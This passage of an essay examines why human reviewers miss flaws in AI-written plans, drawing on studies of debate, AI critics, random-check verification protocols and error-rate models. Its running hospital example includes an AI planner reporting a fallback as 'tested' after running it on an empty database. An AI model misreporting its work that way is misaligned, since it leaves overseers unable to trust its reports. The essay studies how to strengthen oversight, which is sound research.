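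The experiment doesn't show which answers were right. The full tree may have made people exaggerate the branches it named. When the researchers showed the same set of problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to them. A planner can therefore make a risk look smaller by merging it with another. The amount of detail in a branch made little difference, so a single line about the pharmacy might have been enough for the manager to consider it.

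### Why people miss the gaps

Researchers have disagreed about why this happens. One explanation is availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a branch on the page brings its causes to mind. Another is ambiguity. Someone who thinks of a faulty ignition switch but sees no ignition branch may count it as an electrical problem and add it to the battery's share. A third is credibility. Readers may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

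Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately studied which causes people could think of and which branches they assigned those causes to. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the effect, even though people had definite ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

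Each explanation suggests a different remedy for plan review. If people missed the gaps because they trusted the author, we could tell the manager to be more suspicious. That wouldn't help a manager who missed the label printers because they didn't know about them.

Asking the manager to list what is missing could even backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. This mainly affected people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they recalled and did better, though they still allowed too little for what was missing. A manager who has never run a database might struggle to name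 ten missing risks and conclude that the AI had covered nearly everything, so it would be better to ask the pharmacist.

The way a planner expresses a number matters too. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die of it. The average answer was 393. Other people were told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Both groups were estimating the same rate, and a single division converts one answer into the other, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than 60. Likewise, if the hospital has 300,000 patients, its AI could accurately report either that 0.1% of records will need correcting by hand or that 300 patients will have faulty records.

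### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In January 1961 the CIA was planning to land a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. According to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had their staff evaluate the plan.

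*Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gives the Chiefs' 17 conclusions about a plan to land troops in Cuba. About 826 ground troops would face an army of 32,000, including police, and a militia of at least 200,000. The Chiefs thought the air attacks should succeed if they came as a surprise and the CIA was right about Cuba's air defences. They called the supply arrangements "marginal at best". They expected the Cuban army to overrun the landing area eventually unless there was a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements arrived. The staff also noted that the troops had no training in landing from the sea and weren't due to get any. But the final conclusion was that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

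The memorandum gives no odds for "fair". According to Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion, Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, had put the chance of success at about 30%. A reader could easily have taken "fair" to mean better odds than that.

Senior officials discussed the plan and the evaluation on 7 February. A memo on the meeting, quoted in a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation, records that the soundness of the plan was "at no time questioned". But the officials did discuss whether Cubans would rise up and whether the US would have to send its own forces. They don't seem to have read "fair" as a warning that the plan would probably fail, but they hadn't overlooked its main conditions, so that vague word wasn't solely to blame.

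The reviewers also depended on the planners for their facts. Their knowledge of the exile force came from a briefing on 31 January. The CIA had rehearsed the briefing the day before, according to the A-Mark Foundation, and its planners rated the likelihood of success "very high". They used "success" to mean holding the landing area long enough to bring in a provisional government, which is much easier than overthrowing Castro. The Chiefs recognised part of the problem and warned that their view of the troops rested on second- and third-hand reports. They recommended that military officers inspect the force themselves if they could do so without giving the plan away.

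They were less careful about the uprising, although they knew the plan depended on it. The CIA was counting on many local volunteers. The staff wrote that this support "will undoubtedly develop", but admitted that nobody could estimate the numbers. A planning paper of 16 March, now in the National Archives, predicted that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a successful landing. But the CIA's Inspector General later found "no intelligence evidence" that significant numbers would join the invaders, according to the National Security Archive (2026).

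By then the "fair chance" no longer applied to the plan under consideration. The Chiefs had evaluated a landing near the town of Trinidad, where the exiles could retreat into the hills and join guerrillas. In mid-March the CIA presented three other options. According to the A-Mark Foundation, the Chiefs chose the Bay of Pigs but added that none of the three was as likely to succeed as the Trinidad plan. Picking the best of three options doesn't show that any of them is good enough. The exiles landed on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

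More computation wouldn't have helped the Chiefs much. They had identified the crucial assumption, but they needed evidence about it from someone other than the planners, and secrecy made that hard to get. As with the CFC case, though, we can't infer from this one how often reviewers go wrong in this way.

### People judging plans written by AI

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Some people could edit the plans first, some could correct the assistant as it carried them out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

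People who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed ones about as often as correct ones. Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% trusted a flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted a correct one.

These figures make people look somewhat worse than they were, because a flawed plan can still work. The flawed credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time when the assistant carried it out unaided, so trusting it wasn't unreasonable. But a plan for two currency trades never worked unless someone edited it. The plan put both trades in one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one trade. Between 80% and 89% of those who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. The tutorial had covered the one-action rule, though these people may have had little reason to remember it.

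Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to about 3.65 on a five-point scale. Editing did improve the currency plan, which then worked 10% to 13% of the time. But it made all three correct plans worse on average, with success at setting an alarm, for instance, falling from around 92% to around 79%. A reviewer who can edit a plan therefore needs to recognise when it is already correct. The participants were paid online volunteers using an unfamiliar format, and someone who writes such plans for a living would probably do less damage.

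He et al. suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. That seems likely, but the experiment didn't include flawed plans that looked implausible, so it can't rule out that people didn't check the plans.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested whether explanations help people judge plans better. They showed 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of GPT-4o's plans were correct. People correctly accepted or rejected 76% of them without help and 88% with an explanation. Their trust in the planner hardly changed, which is reasonable because half of its plans were still wrong.

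The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, and each one revealed whether the plan was right. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball. People given explanations read the answer before deciding, while the others learned it only afterwards. The improvement therefore came from being told the answer, and it is surprising that people still got 12% wrong. The study doesn't show that a planner's explanations of its own plans would help.

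In another version, people chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from that line on. They then judged 69% of the plans correctly, and their trust was a little higher than with the basic planner. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. But Chen and colleagues suspect that people judged the revised plan less critically because they assumed the planner had corrected itself. The hospital manager who sends the plan back over step 12 may make the same assumption.

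### One adviser or two

Maybe a second AI could challenge the planner's account. Researchers have tested this by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser. They usually choose at random which answer the adviser must defend, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about short stories they weren't allowed to read. Human experts who had read the stories argued for the answers and quoted passages. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of questions. Debate always beat consultancy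 when the consultant's answer was assigned at random, but its advantage over having no adviser was clearest when the judge couldn't see the source text.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, review these experiments and point out that many judges in the 2023 consultancies went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The hospital's AI also obscured evidence, whether or not it meant to, when it wrote "tested" without mentioning the empty database. An opponent who had seen the test log could have quoted it.

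The judges in these story experiments benefited mainly from getting more information. They couldn't read the stories, so the second debater might quote a passage they would never have seen otherwise. An earlier experiment, run by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, supports this. They gave written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to people who hadn't read the full text. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, but well-chosen extracts from the text did.

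Consultancy is also a weak comparison for debate, because its adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and a planner that is usually right would mislead its reviewer less often. But debate has also helped with questions that people already have opinions about. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change, and those who heard two AI advisers argue were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard one. The researchers in all these experiments had an answer key, so they could tell when a judge was wrong.

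### AI critics

A critic can also help when the reviewer already has all the information. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find flaws in summaries of texts they could read for themselves. People found about 50% more flaws when they saw criticisms written by an AI. The AI helped by pointing out flaws they could have found on their own with more searching. The early deletion of the hospital's backup is a flaw of this kind.

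Critics can also be wrong. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

An explanation can save people the work of searching but also mislead them, as Chenglei Si and colleagues found in a fact-checking experiment that year. People who read an AI's explanation were faster than people who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they often believed the explanation when it was wrong. When the AI argued both for and against each claim, people relied on it less blindly, but they still did no better than those who used the search engine.

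A second AI that relies only on the planner's description of the hospital won't know facts about the hospital that the description leaves out, however well it argues. Given only the plan, it could notice the early deletion, ask what "tested" means, and perhaps explain why a hospital needs an audit trail. But to learn that the pharmacy's printers read the old database, it would need access to the network logs, or someone in the pharmacy to ask.

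### Explanations that a reader can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reached the answer isn't enough. If the manager asks why the AI says the fallback was tested, the AI could truthfully reassure them that it ran the whole procedure and got no errors. Or it could show them the test log, which contains the line "patient records restored: 0". The log explains less about how the test worked, but it lets the manager see the problem.

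This also fits Chen and colleagues' result, since people could look for the missing move in the plan. But being able to check a statement doesn't help if the reader doesn't see why it matters, as with the hospital's lost amendment history.

Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure in which the reviewer chooses what to check and the AI supplies the details. Only checks that the reviewer has carried out count as evidence, not answers that merely clarify or persuade. In their example, someone reviewing a conference timetable picks one of its requirements at random and compares it with the records. If at least one of the timetable's *J* requirements fails, this check has at least a 1 in *J* chance of exposing the problem, whatever the AI says.

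If one of 40 requirements fails, a reviewer who picks a requirement at random each time needs 119 checks for a 95% chance of finding the failure, so going through all 40 in order would be quicker. Random checks save work only when an error shows up in many places, as it does when you check the product of two large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of tables A and B, you can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five such checks miss the error at most once in 32. For tables with 100 rows and columns, each check takes at most 30,000 multiplications, while working out the product directly takes a million.

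Unlike the debate theorems, Zhang and colleagues' proofs allow for human mistakes. More checks make a bad plan less likely to pass, but they also make it more likely that a good one is rejected by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and any mistake leads to rejection, a good plan has only a 45% chance of passing 40 checks. Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only with language models in both roles, and the answers that passed weren't consistently more accurate than the rest.

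The procedure also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, such as "the fallback has restored real patient records". And the planner mustn't influence the random choice of what to check. If the manager checks only the steps that the AI recommends in its summary, the guarantee doesn't apply, even if they all pass.

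## What would be a better measure?

Almost any failure can be redescribed as a shortage of computation, including every failure in the hospital review. Defenders of complexity theory can say that the manager skimmed step 31 because a brain can process only so much in 20 minutes, and that nobody thought of the label printers because a hospital contains far too many things to think about. They can then argue that complexity theory already covers all five conditions. But the redescription is useful only if it helps predict something that the plain description doesn't, such as which flaws people will miss or which remedy will work.

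### Attention as a computing resource

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij made this idea precise in 2008 as the "tractable cognition thesis". Brains are finite and people have to act in time, so people can only do reliably what a brain can compute within those limits. If a theory implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem, the theory is wrong or leaves out some restriction on the inputs. Van Rooij also argued that P is too strict a limit, because a mind can cope with exponential growth as long as the quantity that drives it stays small, like the five uncertain steps in the hospital plan.

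This leads to the prediction that adding uncertain steps that affect each other should harm a review more than adding the same number of routine ones. But the thesis only describes the limits of what people can do, and people also fail at tasks within those limits. It doesn't explain why some physicists let through a dose of 66 gray that should have been 60, because comparing two numbers is tractable by any standard.

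Resource rationality is a related approach to predicting what people will do with the capacity they have. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that people use their limited computing power about as well as they can. Suppose one pair of steps in 10,000 hides a flaw that would cause 100 hours of extra work for the hospital. Checking a pair then saves 36 seconds on average, so a 30-second check is barely worth doing. If such flaws were half as common, the check would save only 18 seconds, and a sensible manager would skip it. People do look less carefully when flaws are rare, as this reasoning predicts.

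The approach has more trouble explaining why the code reviewers were much more likely to notice private data in a log if someone had asked them to look for security flaws. The request didn't give them more time or make the flaw more harmful. It may have changed their beliefs about what was worth checking, but if researchers infer those beliefs from the behaviour, the theory fits any result. To test the theory, they would have to measure what reviewers believe about flaws before the review starts.

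### The frame problem and the halting problem

Missing the label printers is an example of what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems* (Dietrich and Fields, 2020) argues that this problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem in an open environment, where nobody can list everything that exists. If this is right, no algorithm can reliably find a plan's side effects, and missing the printers was a computational failure after all.

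The proof is about a finite agent in a world larger than itself. The agent observes only part of the world, but the unobserved part affects what it will see next. According to the first half of the proof, the agent can't predict what the whole system will do because it doesn't know the state of the unobserved part, and therefore can't decide whether the system halts.

The agent is short of information, and an unlimited computer wouldn't help it. The halting problem, by contrast, is unsolvable even for someone who has the complete program and its input. In the second half of their proof, Dietrich and Fields argue that because halting is undecidable, the agent can't tell whether its own next state will be a halting state. But halting is undecidable only when the number of steps is unlimited. Anyone who has the full state and rules can find the next state by carrying out one step, and an agent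 that lacks the rules is again short of information. So the proof doesn't show that the two problems are equivalent.

Even if Dietrich and Fields's proof were sound, a hospital couldn't use it to predict which of its plans will have the worse surprises. They count climate change and antibiotic resistance as failures to solve the frame problem, but their theorem would apply equally to moving a chair. Their division of the world into observed and unobserved parts is more helpful. The printers were in the unobserved part, and logging the old database's connections for a week would move them into the observed part.

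Scott Aaronson makes a stronger case for complexity in a 2011 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He points out that people can know some facts without knowing everything that follows from them. For example, someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing the factors of a 600-digit number. Likewise, a plan can contain all the information needed to reveal a flaw while its reader has no practical way to extract it. This helps explain the first of the five conditions, being able to compute the answer.

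The same essay has a good test for empty redescriptions. Some philosophers have suggested that a waterfall could count as playing chess if we chose a suitable way to read its splashes as moves. Aaronson asks how much of the computation happens in the translation. If a program that translated splashes into moves would have to work out the chess itself, and would run no faster with the waterfall than without it, the waterfall contributes nothing. We can apply the same test to treating the printers as a search problem. Someone has to write down the possibilities to search, and because the list has to include devices that read the old database, anyone who can write it has already done most of the review.

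### Comparing the planner's model with the reviewer's

In 2017 the planning researchers Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed "model reconciliation", a computational account of explanation that passes this test. When a plan looks wrong to a person, the program compares its own model with the person's and looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the plan look right. In the robot example, a reviewer who doesn't know that putting down a ball drains the battery will want to cut the empty round trip, and learning that one fact changes their judgment.

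Finding the right facts takes substantial computation. If the two models differ in 40 places, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sets of corrections, though only about 10,700 contain three or fewer. The result is also a prediction that a particular sentence will change the reviewer's mind. Researchers can test this by giving some reviewers that sentence and others a different true one.

The method needs both models in writing, but the hospital manager has never written one down, so the AI would have to guess what the manager's model contains. If neither model mentions the printers, there is no difference to find. The method also changes the person's model to match the planner's, so when the planner is mistaken, a successful explanation leads the person to make the same mistake. A safety review also needs people to correct the planner's model when they know things the planner doesn't.

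### Counting messages

Hamilton and colleagues distinguish where information is held from where the computing takes place. The pharmacist knows about the printers and the manager makes the decision, so the hospital's problem may be communication. Theorists can measure that too, for example with debate query complexity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to count the bits a judge has to read. But it counts every bit equally, whether the question is which version of a library is installed or whether it matters that the amendment history is gone.

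Another possible measure is how much two parties must say before they agree. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities and update them correctly can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, worked out how long it takes to get there. Two people take turns announcing their estimates, and each updates on what the other has said. To bring the estimates within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need on the order of

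1/(δε²) messages.

With ε and δ both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. The number doesn't depend on how much either person knows, and each message can be as short as two bits. Aaronson had expected complexity to explain why honest people disagree, but concluded that it isn't a major barrier. The thinking between messages is harder. He gives a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate the procedure, but calls it impractical because the time it takes grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion for these values. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives similar bounds for people who have to agree on several quantities at once.

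Real conversations look nothing like this. Suppose Alice thinks useful quantum computers have a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, and Bob says 5%. If they meet Aumann's conditions, Alice should expect Bob to move, on average, all the way to 90% after she tells him her estimate.

People can also agree and be wrong, which is a more serious problem for plan review. Suppose the migration works on only one of two equally common versions of the database software. The AI knows which version the plan needs, and the manager knows which one the hospital has. Each puts the chance of success at 50%, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. They agree immediately, although together they had enough information to determine whether the migration would work.

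Aaronson says that whether the agreed estimate matches reality is "irrelevant" to what he is measuring. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question the conditions under which the agreed estimate would be approximately correct. By this measure, rubber-stamping is the easiest kind of review, because a manager who adopts every estimate the AI gives needs only one message to reach agreement.

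The number of messages also depends on the procedure people follow. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who try to agree on the best action by exchanging their current opinions. They may exchange arbitrarily many bits even on problems that a short conversation could solve, so a long discussion doesn't prove that the question is hard.

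Aumann's theorem assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped that assumption and asked how long people and AI systems would then need to agree on several objectives. The current version of that work, Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, *N* participants with *M* objectives need at least on the order of

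M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

whatever procedure they use and however much computing power they have. Going from two participants and one objective to six participants and five objectives multiplies this minimum by 45.

For one broad class of procedures, the minimum also grows with the number of possible states of the world, and Nayebi's own procedure has the same dependence. Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so this growth comes from the different starting beliefs. This suggests that a planner and a reviewer should compare their basic assumptions before they argue about details.

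Bringing in the pharmacist, who knows about the printers, is the most useful thing the manager could do, yet it makes review look harder by this measure, because going from two participants to three multiplies the minimum by 2.25. Nayebi also assumes that people can evaluate any state of the world, so nobody in his model lacks the concepts to do so. His practical advice is sounder. He recommends aiming oversight at safety-critical cases instead of spreading it evenly, because rare and very damaging situations hardly ever turn up in a sample.

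### What a check costs and what it catches

Economists would start with the price of a check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write it as

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience.

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, and years for an investment in a start-up. The cost of a check is divided by the checker's experience, because experts can foresee results that others have to wait for. An expert with four times the experience of another checker and twice the wage costs half as much per check. If experts are so scarce that they earn five times the other checker's wage, each check costs a quarter more. A company verifies a task only when doing so costs less than it is worth to the company.

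This measure ranks the flaws in the hospital's plan in a way that complexity theory can't. A trial run would expose the wrong order of steps 12 and 15 within minutes. The printers would fail on Monday morning. The missing amendment history might be discovered only years later, when someone asks who changed a dose, so it is by far the hardest of the three to verify.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that "human verification bandwidth" is becoming the binding constraint on economic growth, because someone who can judge the work of one AI agent can't judge the work of a hundred at once. They expect the shortage to get worse as AI takes over the routine work in which people used to gain experience. This is a theory, and they haven't measured the terms in the formula. The theory also assumes that a check succeeds once somebody has paid for it, but the radiotherapy clinics paid for every review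 and still missed many errors.

Error rates would be a better measure because they count what reviewers catch. Sensitivity (the share of bad plans caught) and specificity (the share of good plans passed) can also be used to work out whether a review saves time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of plans are bad, a bad plan takes 100 hours to repair, a false alarm wastes 5 hours and a review takes 1 hour. A reviewer who catches 20% of bad plans and wrongly flags 10% of good ones saves 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 hours per plan, loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45 hours to false alarms and spends 1 hour reviewing, for a net saving of about half an hour. A second hour of review would be worthwhile if it doubled the catch rate without adding false alarms, because the net saving would rise to about an hour and a half.

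Error rates count every miss, whatever the cause, so they cover all five ways to fail. That makes them the best overall score, but a hospital that learns its managers catch 20% of bad plans still doesn't know whether to buy software or call the pharmacy. The rates also vary with the kind of flaw and how often flaws occur, so a figure from one clinic may not apply to another.

### When each check can go wrong

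A small error rate per check can become a large one over a whole review, and Zhang and colleagues give formulas for this. Take the earlier example of random checks on a plan where one of 40 requirements fails. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, the broken plan passes a check with probability at most 1 − *c*/40. After *n* checks,

chance of accepting the broken plan ≤ (1 − c/40)ⁿ

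chance of accepting a sound plan ≥ cⁿ

assuming that the AI always supplies the records the reviewer asks for. More checks lower both numbers.

With 119 checks, a perfect reviewer has less than a 5% chance of passing a plan that breaks a requirement, and always passes a sound plan. If the reviewer makes a mistake on 2% of checks, the chance that a sound plan passes all 119 could be as low as 0.98¹¹⁹, or about 9%. The reviewer also needs two more checks to keep the chance of passing a flawed plan below 5%, because some of the mistakes would let the broken requirement through. A sound plan's actual chance of passing could be higher than 9%, because a reviewer can misread a record and still correctly conclude that the requirement holds.

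To guarantee that a sound plan passes 119 checks nine times out of ten, the reviewer could make only about one mistake in 1,100 checks. It's much easier to change the procedure:

| Procedure, with mistakes on 2% of checks | Broken plan accepted, at most | Sound plan accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 121 random checks | 5% | 9% |
| All 40 requirements, once each | 2% | 45% |
| All 40, rejecting only if a requirement fails twice | 4% | 98% |

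Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects a plan at the first failed check, so it doesn't include the second look in the last row. That row assumes that the second look is independent of the first. If the reviewer marked the requirement as failed because they misunderstood it, they will probably do so again.

The theory also shows that a review can be too long. In one example, a single check exposes a false claim 80% of the time if the reviewer carries it out correctly. The reviewer does so 98.5% of the time at first, but fatigue makes this slightly less likely with each check. The goal is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. One check isn't enough to meet this goal. Any number from 2 to 11 is guaranteed to meet it, but with 12 or more the guarantee fails because the reviewer has too many chances to reject a true claim.

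Some reviews require more checks than the reviewer has time for. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference with ten sessions and 100 requirements, and a reviewer who has time for 20 checks and carries out 90% of them correctly. To meet the usual 5% limit on false acceptance, the reviewer would need 332 passed checks in a row. If they chose checks at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise followed up whatever looked suspicious, they would need 1,663, because the theory does not account for how well suspicion can guide them to errors.

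Splitting a review into small checks helps only if the small checks are much easier. In another example, a person verifies the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. They accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time if they work out the whole product, compared with up to 3.3% if they use five smaller random tests. These figures depend on an assumption about how mentally demanding each method is. If the full calculation is half as demanding as assumed, its maximum falls to 3.4%, and the smaller tests have almost no advantage.

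No one has yet measured these reliabilities in people using the procedure. Even an average from an experiment wouldn't be enough for the guarantee, because the planner might answer truthfully but lay out the records so that they are hard to compare.

### A chain of five conditions

We can compare the five conditions directly by following 1,000 bad plans through a review and seeing where their flaws go undetected. The percentages here are invented to show the method.

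The model contains the harmful consequence in 60% of the plans, which leaves 600. In 90% of those the reviewer has the concept needed to recognise the harm, which leaves 540. The planner's account is accurate in 80% of those, leaving 432. The reviewer looks at the right part of the plan half the time, leaving 216, and works out the answer correctly in 95% of those. The review catches 205 of the 1,000 bad plans, or 20.5%:

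0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.205

Each figure is a conditional probability, which means that it applies only to the plans that got past the earlier conditions. Now suppose the hospital could make one condition hold every time:

| Condition | How often it holds | Catch rate if it always held |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can compute the answer | 95% | 21.6% |
| The reviewer has the concept | 90% | 22.8% |
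| The planner's account is accurate | 80% | 25.7% |
| The model contains the consequence | 60% | 34.2% |
| The reviewer looks | 50% | 41.0% |

With these figures, an unlimited computer would add about one percentage point to the catch rate, while perfect attention would double it. But the hospital can't achieve perfect attention, so the binding constraint depends on how much a realistic remedy achieves for the time it takes. Suppose an hour with the department heads raises the model figure from 60% to 80%, and a checklist that takes an hour to write raises attention from 50% to 70%. The hour with the department heads would raise the catch rate to 27.4%, and the checklist would raise it to 28.7%.

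The two remedies together would raise the catch rate to 38.3%. This gain of 17.8 points is larger than the 15 points we get by adding their separate gains, because the checklist also helps reviewers notice some of the things the department heads added to the model. For the same reason, computation matters more as the other conditions improve. If all the others held every time, the catch rate would be 95%, and the remaining misses would all be due to computation.

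The table also assumes that improving one condition doesn't change the others. Suppose software that does the calculations perfectly makes the manager a little complacent, and attention drops from 50% to 45%. The catch rate then falls to 19.4%, and the hospital would have been better off without the software. More time is also hard to place in the table, because it lets the manager both look at more steps and calculate more carefully.

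The 50% figure for attention comes from plans with an accurate account, and it may be too high for plans whose accounts had to be corrected. The misleading accounts may also have been reassuring, and managers may have had other reasons to relax about those plans. If managers would look at the right part of only 30% of them even after the AI corrected its summary, fixing every account would raise the catch rate to 23.6% instead of 25.7%.

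Multiplying figures from different studies would also be a mistake. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of bad plan. For the first, the model always contains the consequence but reviewers look only 20% of the time, and for the second, the model contains it 20% of the time and reviewers look 80% of the time. Multiplying the averages, 60% and 50%, gives 30% of plans meeting both conditions, but the true figure is 18%.

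A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers work from the same model. If reviewers share the model's gaps but are otherwise independent, two would catch 34% of the bad plans, and even a hundred couldn't catch more than 60%. That limit doesn't apply if the second reviewer comes from the pharmacy and brings a different model.

The chain leaves out reviewers who reject a bad plan without finding its flaw. A rule against deleting anything in the first week would have saved the hospital's backup whether or not the manager noticed step 31. Such rules also cause false alarms, which the chain doesn't count.

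### Plans with planted flaws

Estimating the real figures would take an experiment in which researchers know what is wrong with each plan. They could write realistic plans, plant one flaw in some of them, and assign reviewers at random to get extra time, software, a prompt or more information. With two levels of each, there are 16 combinations, which would show how the remedies interact as well as what each does alone. The hospital's five flaws lead to different predictions:

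| Planted flaw | What should help | What shouldn't help much |
|---|---|---|
| Step 12 needs something from step 15 | Software that checks the order of steps | A list of connected devices |
| The label printers read the old database | A list of connected devices | More time with the plan |
| The new system drops the amendment history | A short explanation of audit trails | Software that checks the order of steps |
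| Step 31 deletes the backup too early | A prompt to check every deletion | A list of connected devices |
| The AI "tested" the fallback on an empty database | The full test log | More time with the summary |

If more time or better software helped with the printers, the diagnosis would be wrong and the defenders of complexity would be at least partly right.

Researchers can also test complexity directly by keeping the facts, the prompt and the length of the plan the same and varying only how many steps a reviewer has to combine to see the flaw. If reviewers catch a flaw that involves two steps but miss one that involves six, even when told which steps to examine, then computation limits them. If they aren't told, they might miss the six-step flaw just because the relevant steps are harder to find.

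Interviews after the review could help locate the failure. When a reviewer has missed a flaw, the researcher gives one hint at a time, first pointing out the steps to look at, then supplying the missing fact, then explaining why it matters. The hint that makes the reviewer see the problem suggests which condition failed. The order of the hints could affect which one works, so the researcher should vary it. Zhang and colleagues propose a study that would complement these interviews. It would compare one overall review, a series of small checks with the evidence provided in advance, and the same checks with evidence the reviewer has to request, all within the same total time.

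Researchers can also use the chain to estimate how large such a study would have to be. With the invented figures, perfect attention raises the catch rate from 20.5% to 41%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 75 reviews of flawed plans in each group. Perfect computation raises the catch rate only to 21.6%, and detecting that gain would take about 22,000 reviews in each group.

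These numbers count only reviews of flawed plans. If half the plans have flaws, people will look harder for them than they do at work, and the study will overestimate how closely people normally pay attention. If the researchers instead put a flaw in one plan out of 20, they need 1,500 reviews in total to get 75 reviews of flawed plans. It would take less work to slip the flawed plans into reviews that people are already doing, as the doctors who planted errors in chart rounds did, with someone standing by to stop any flawed plan that gets approved.
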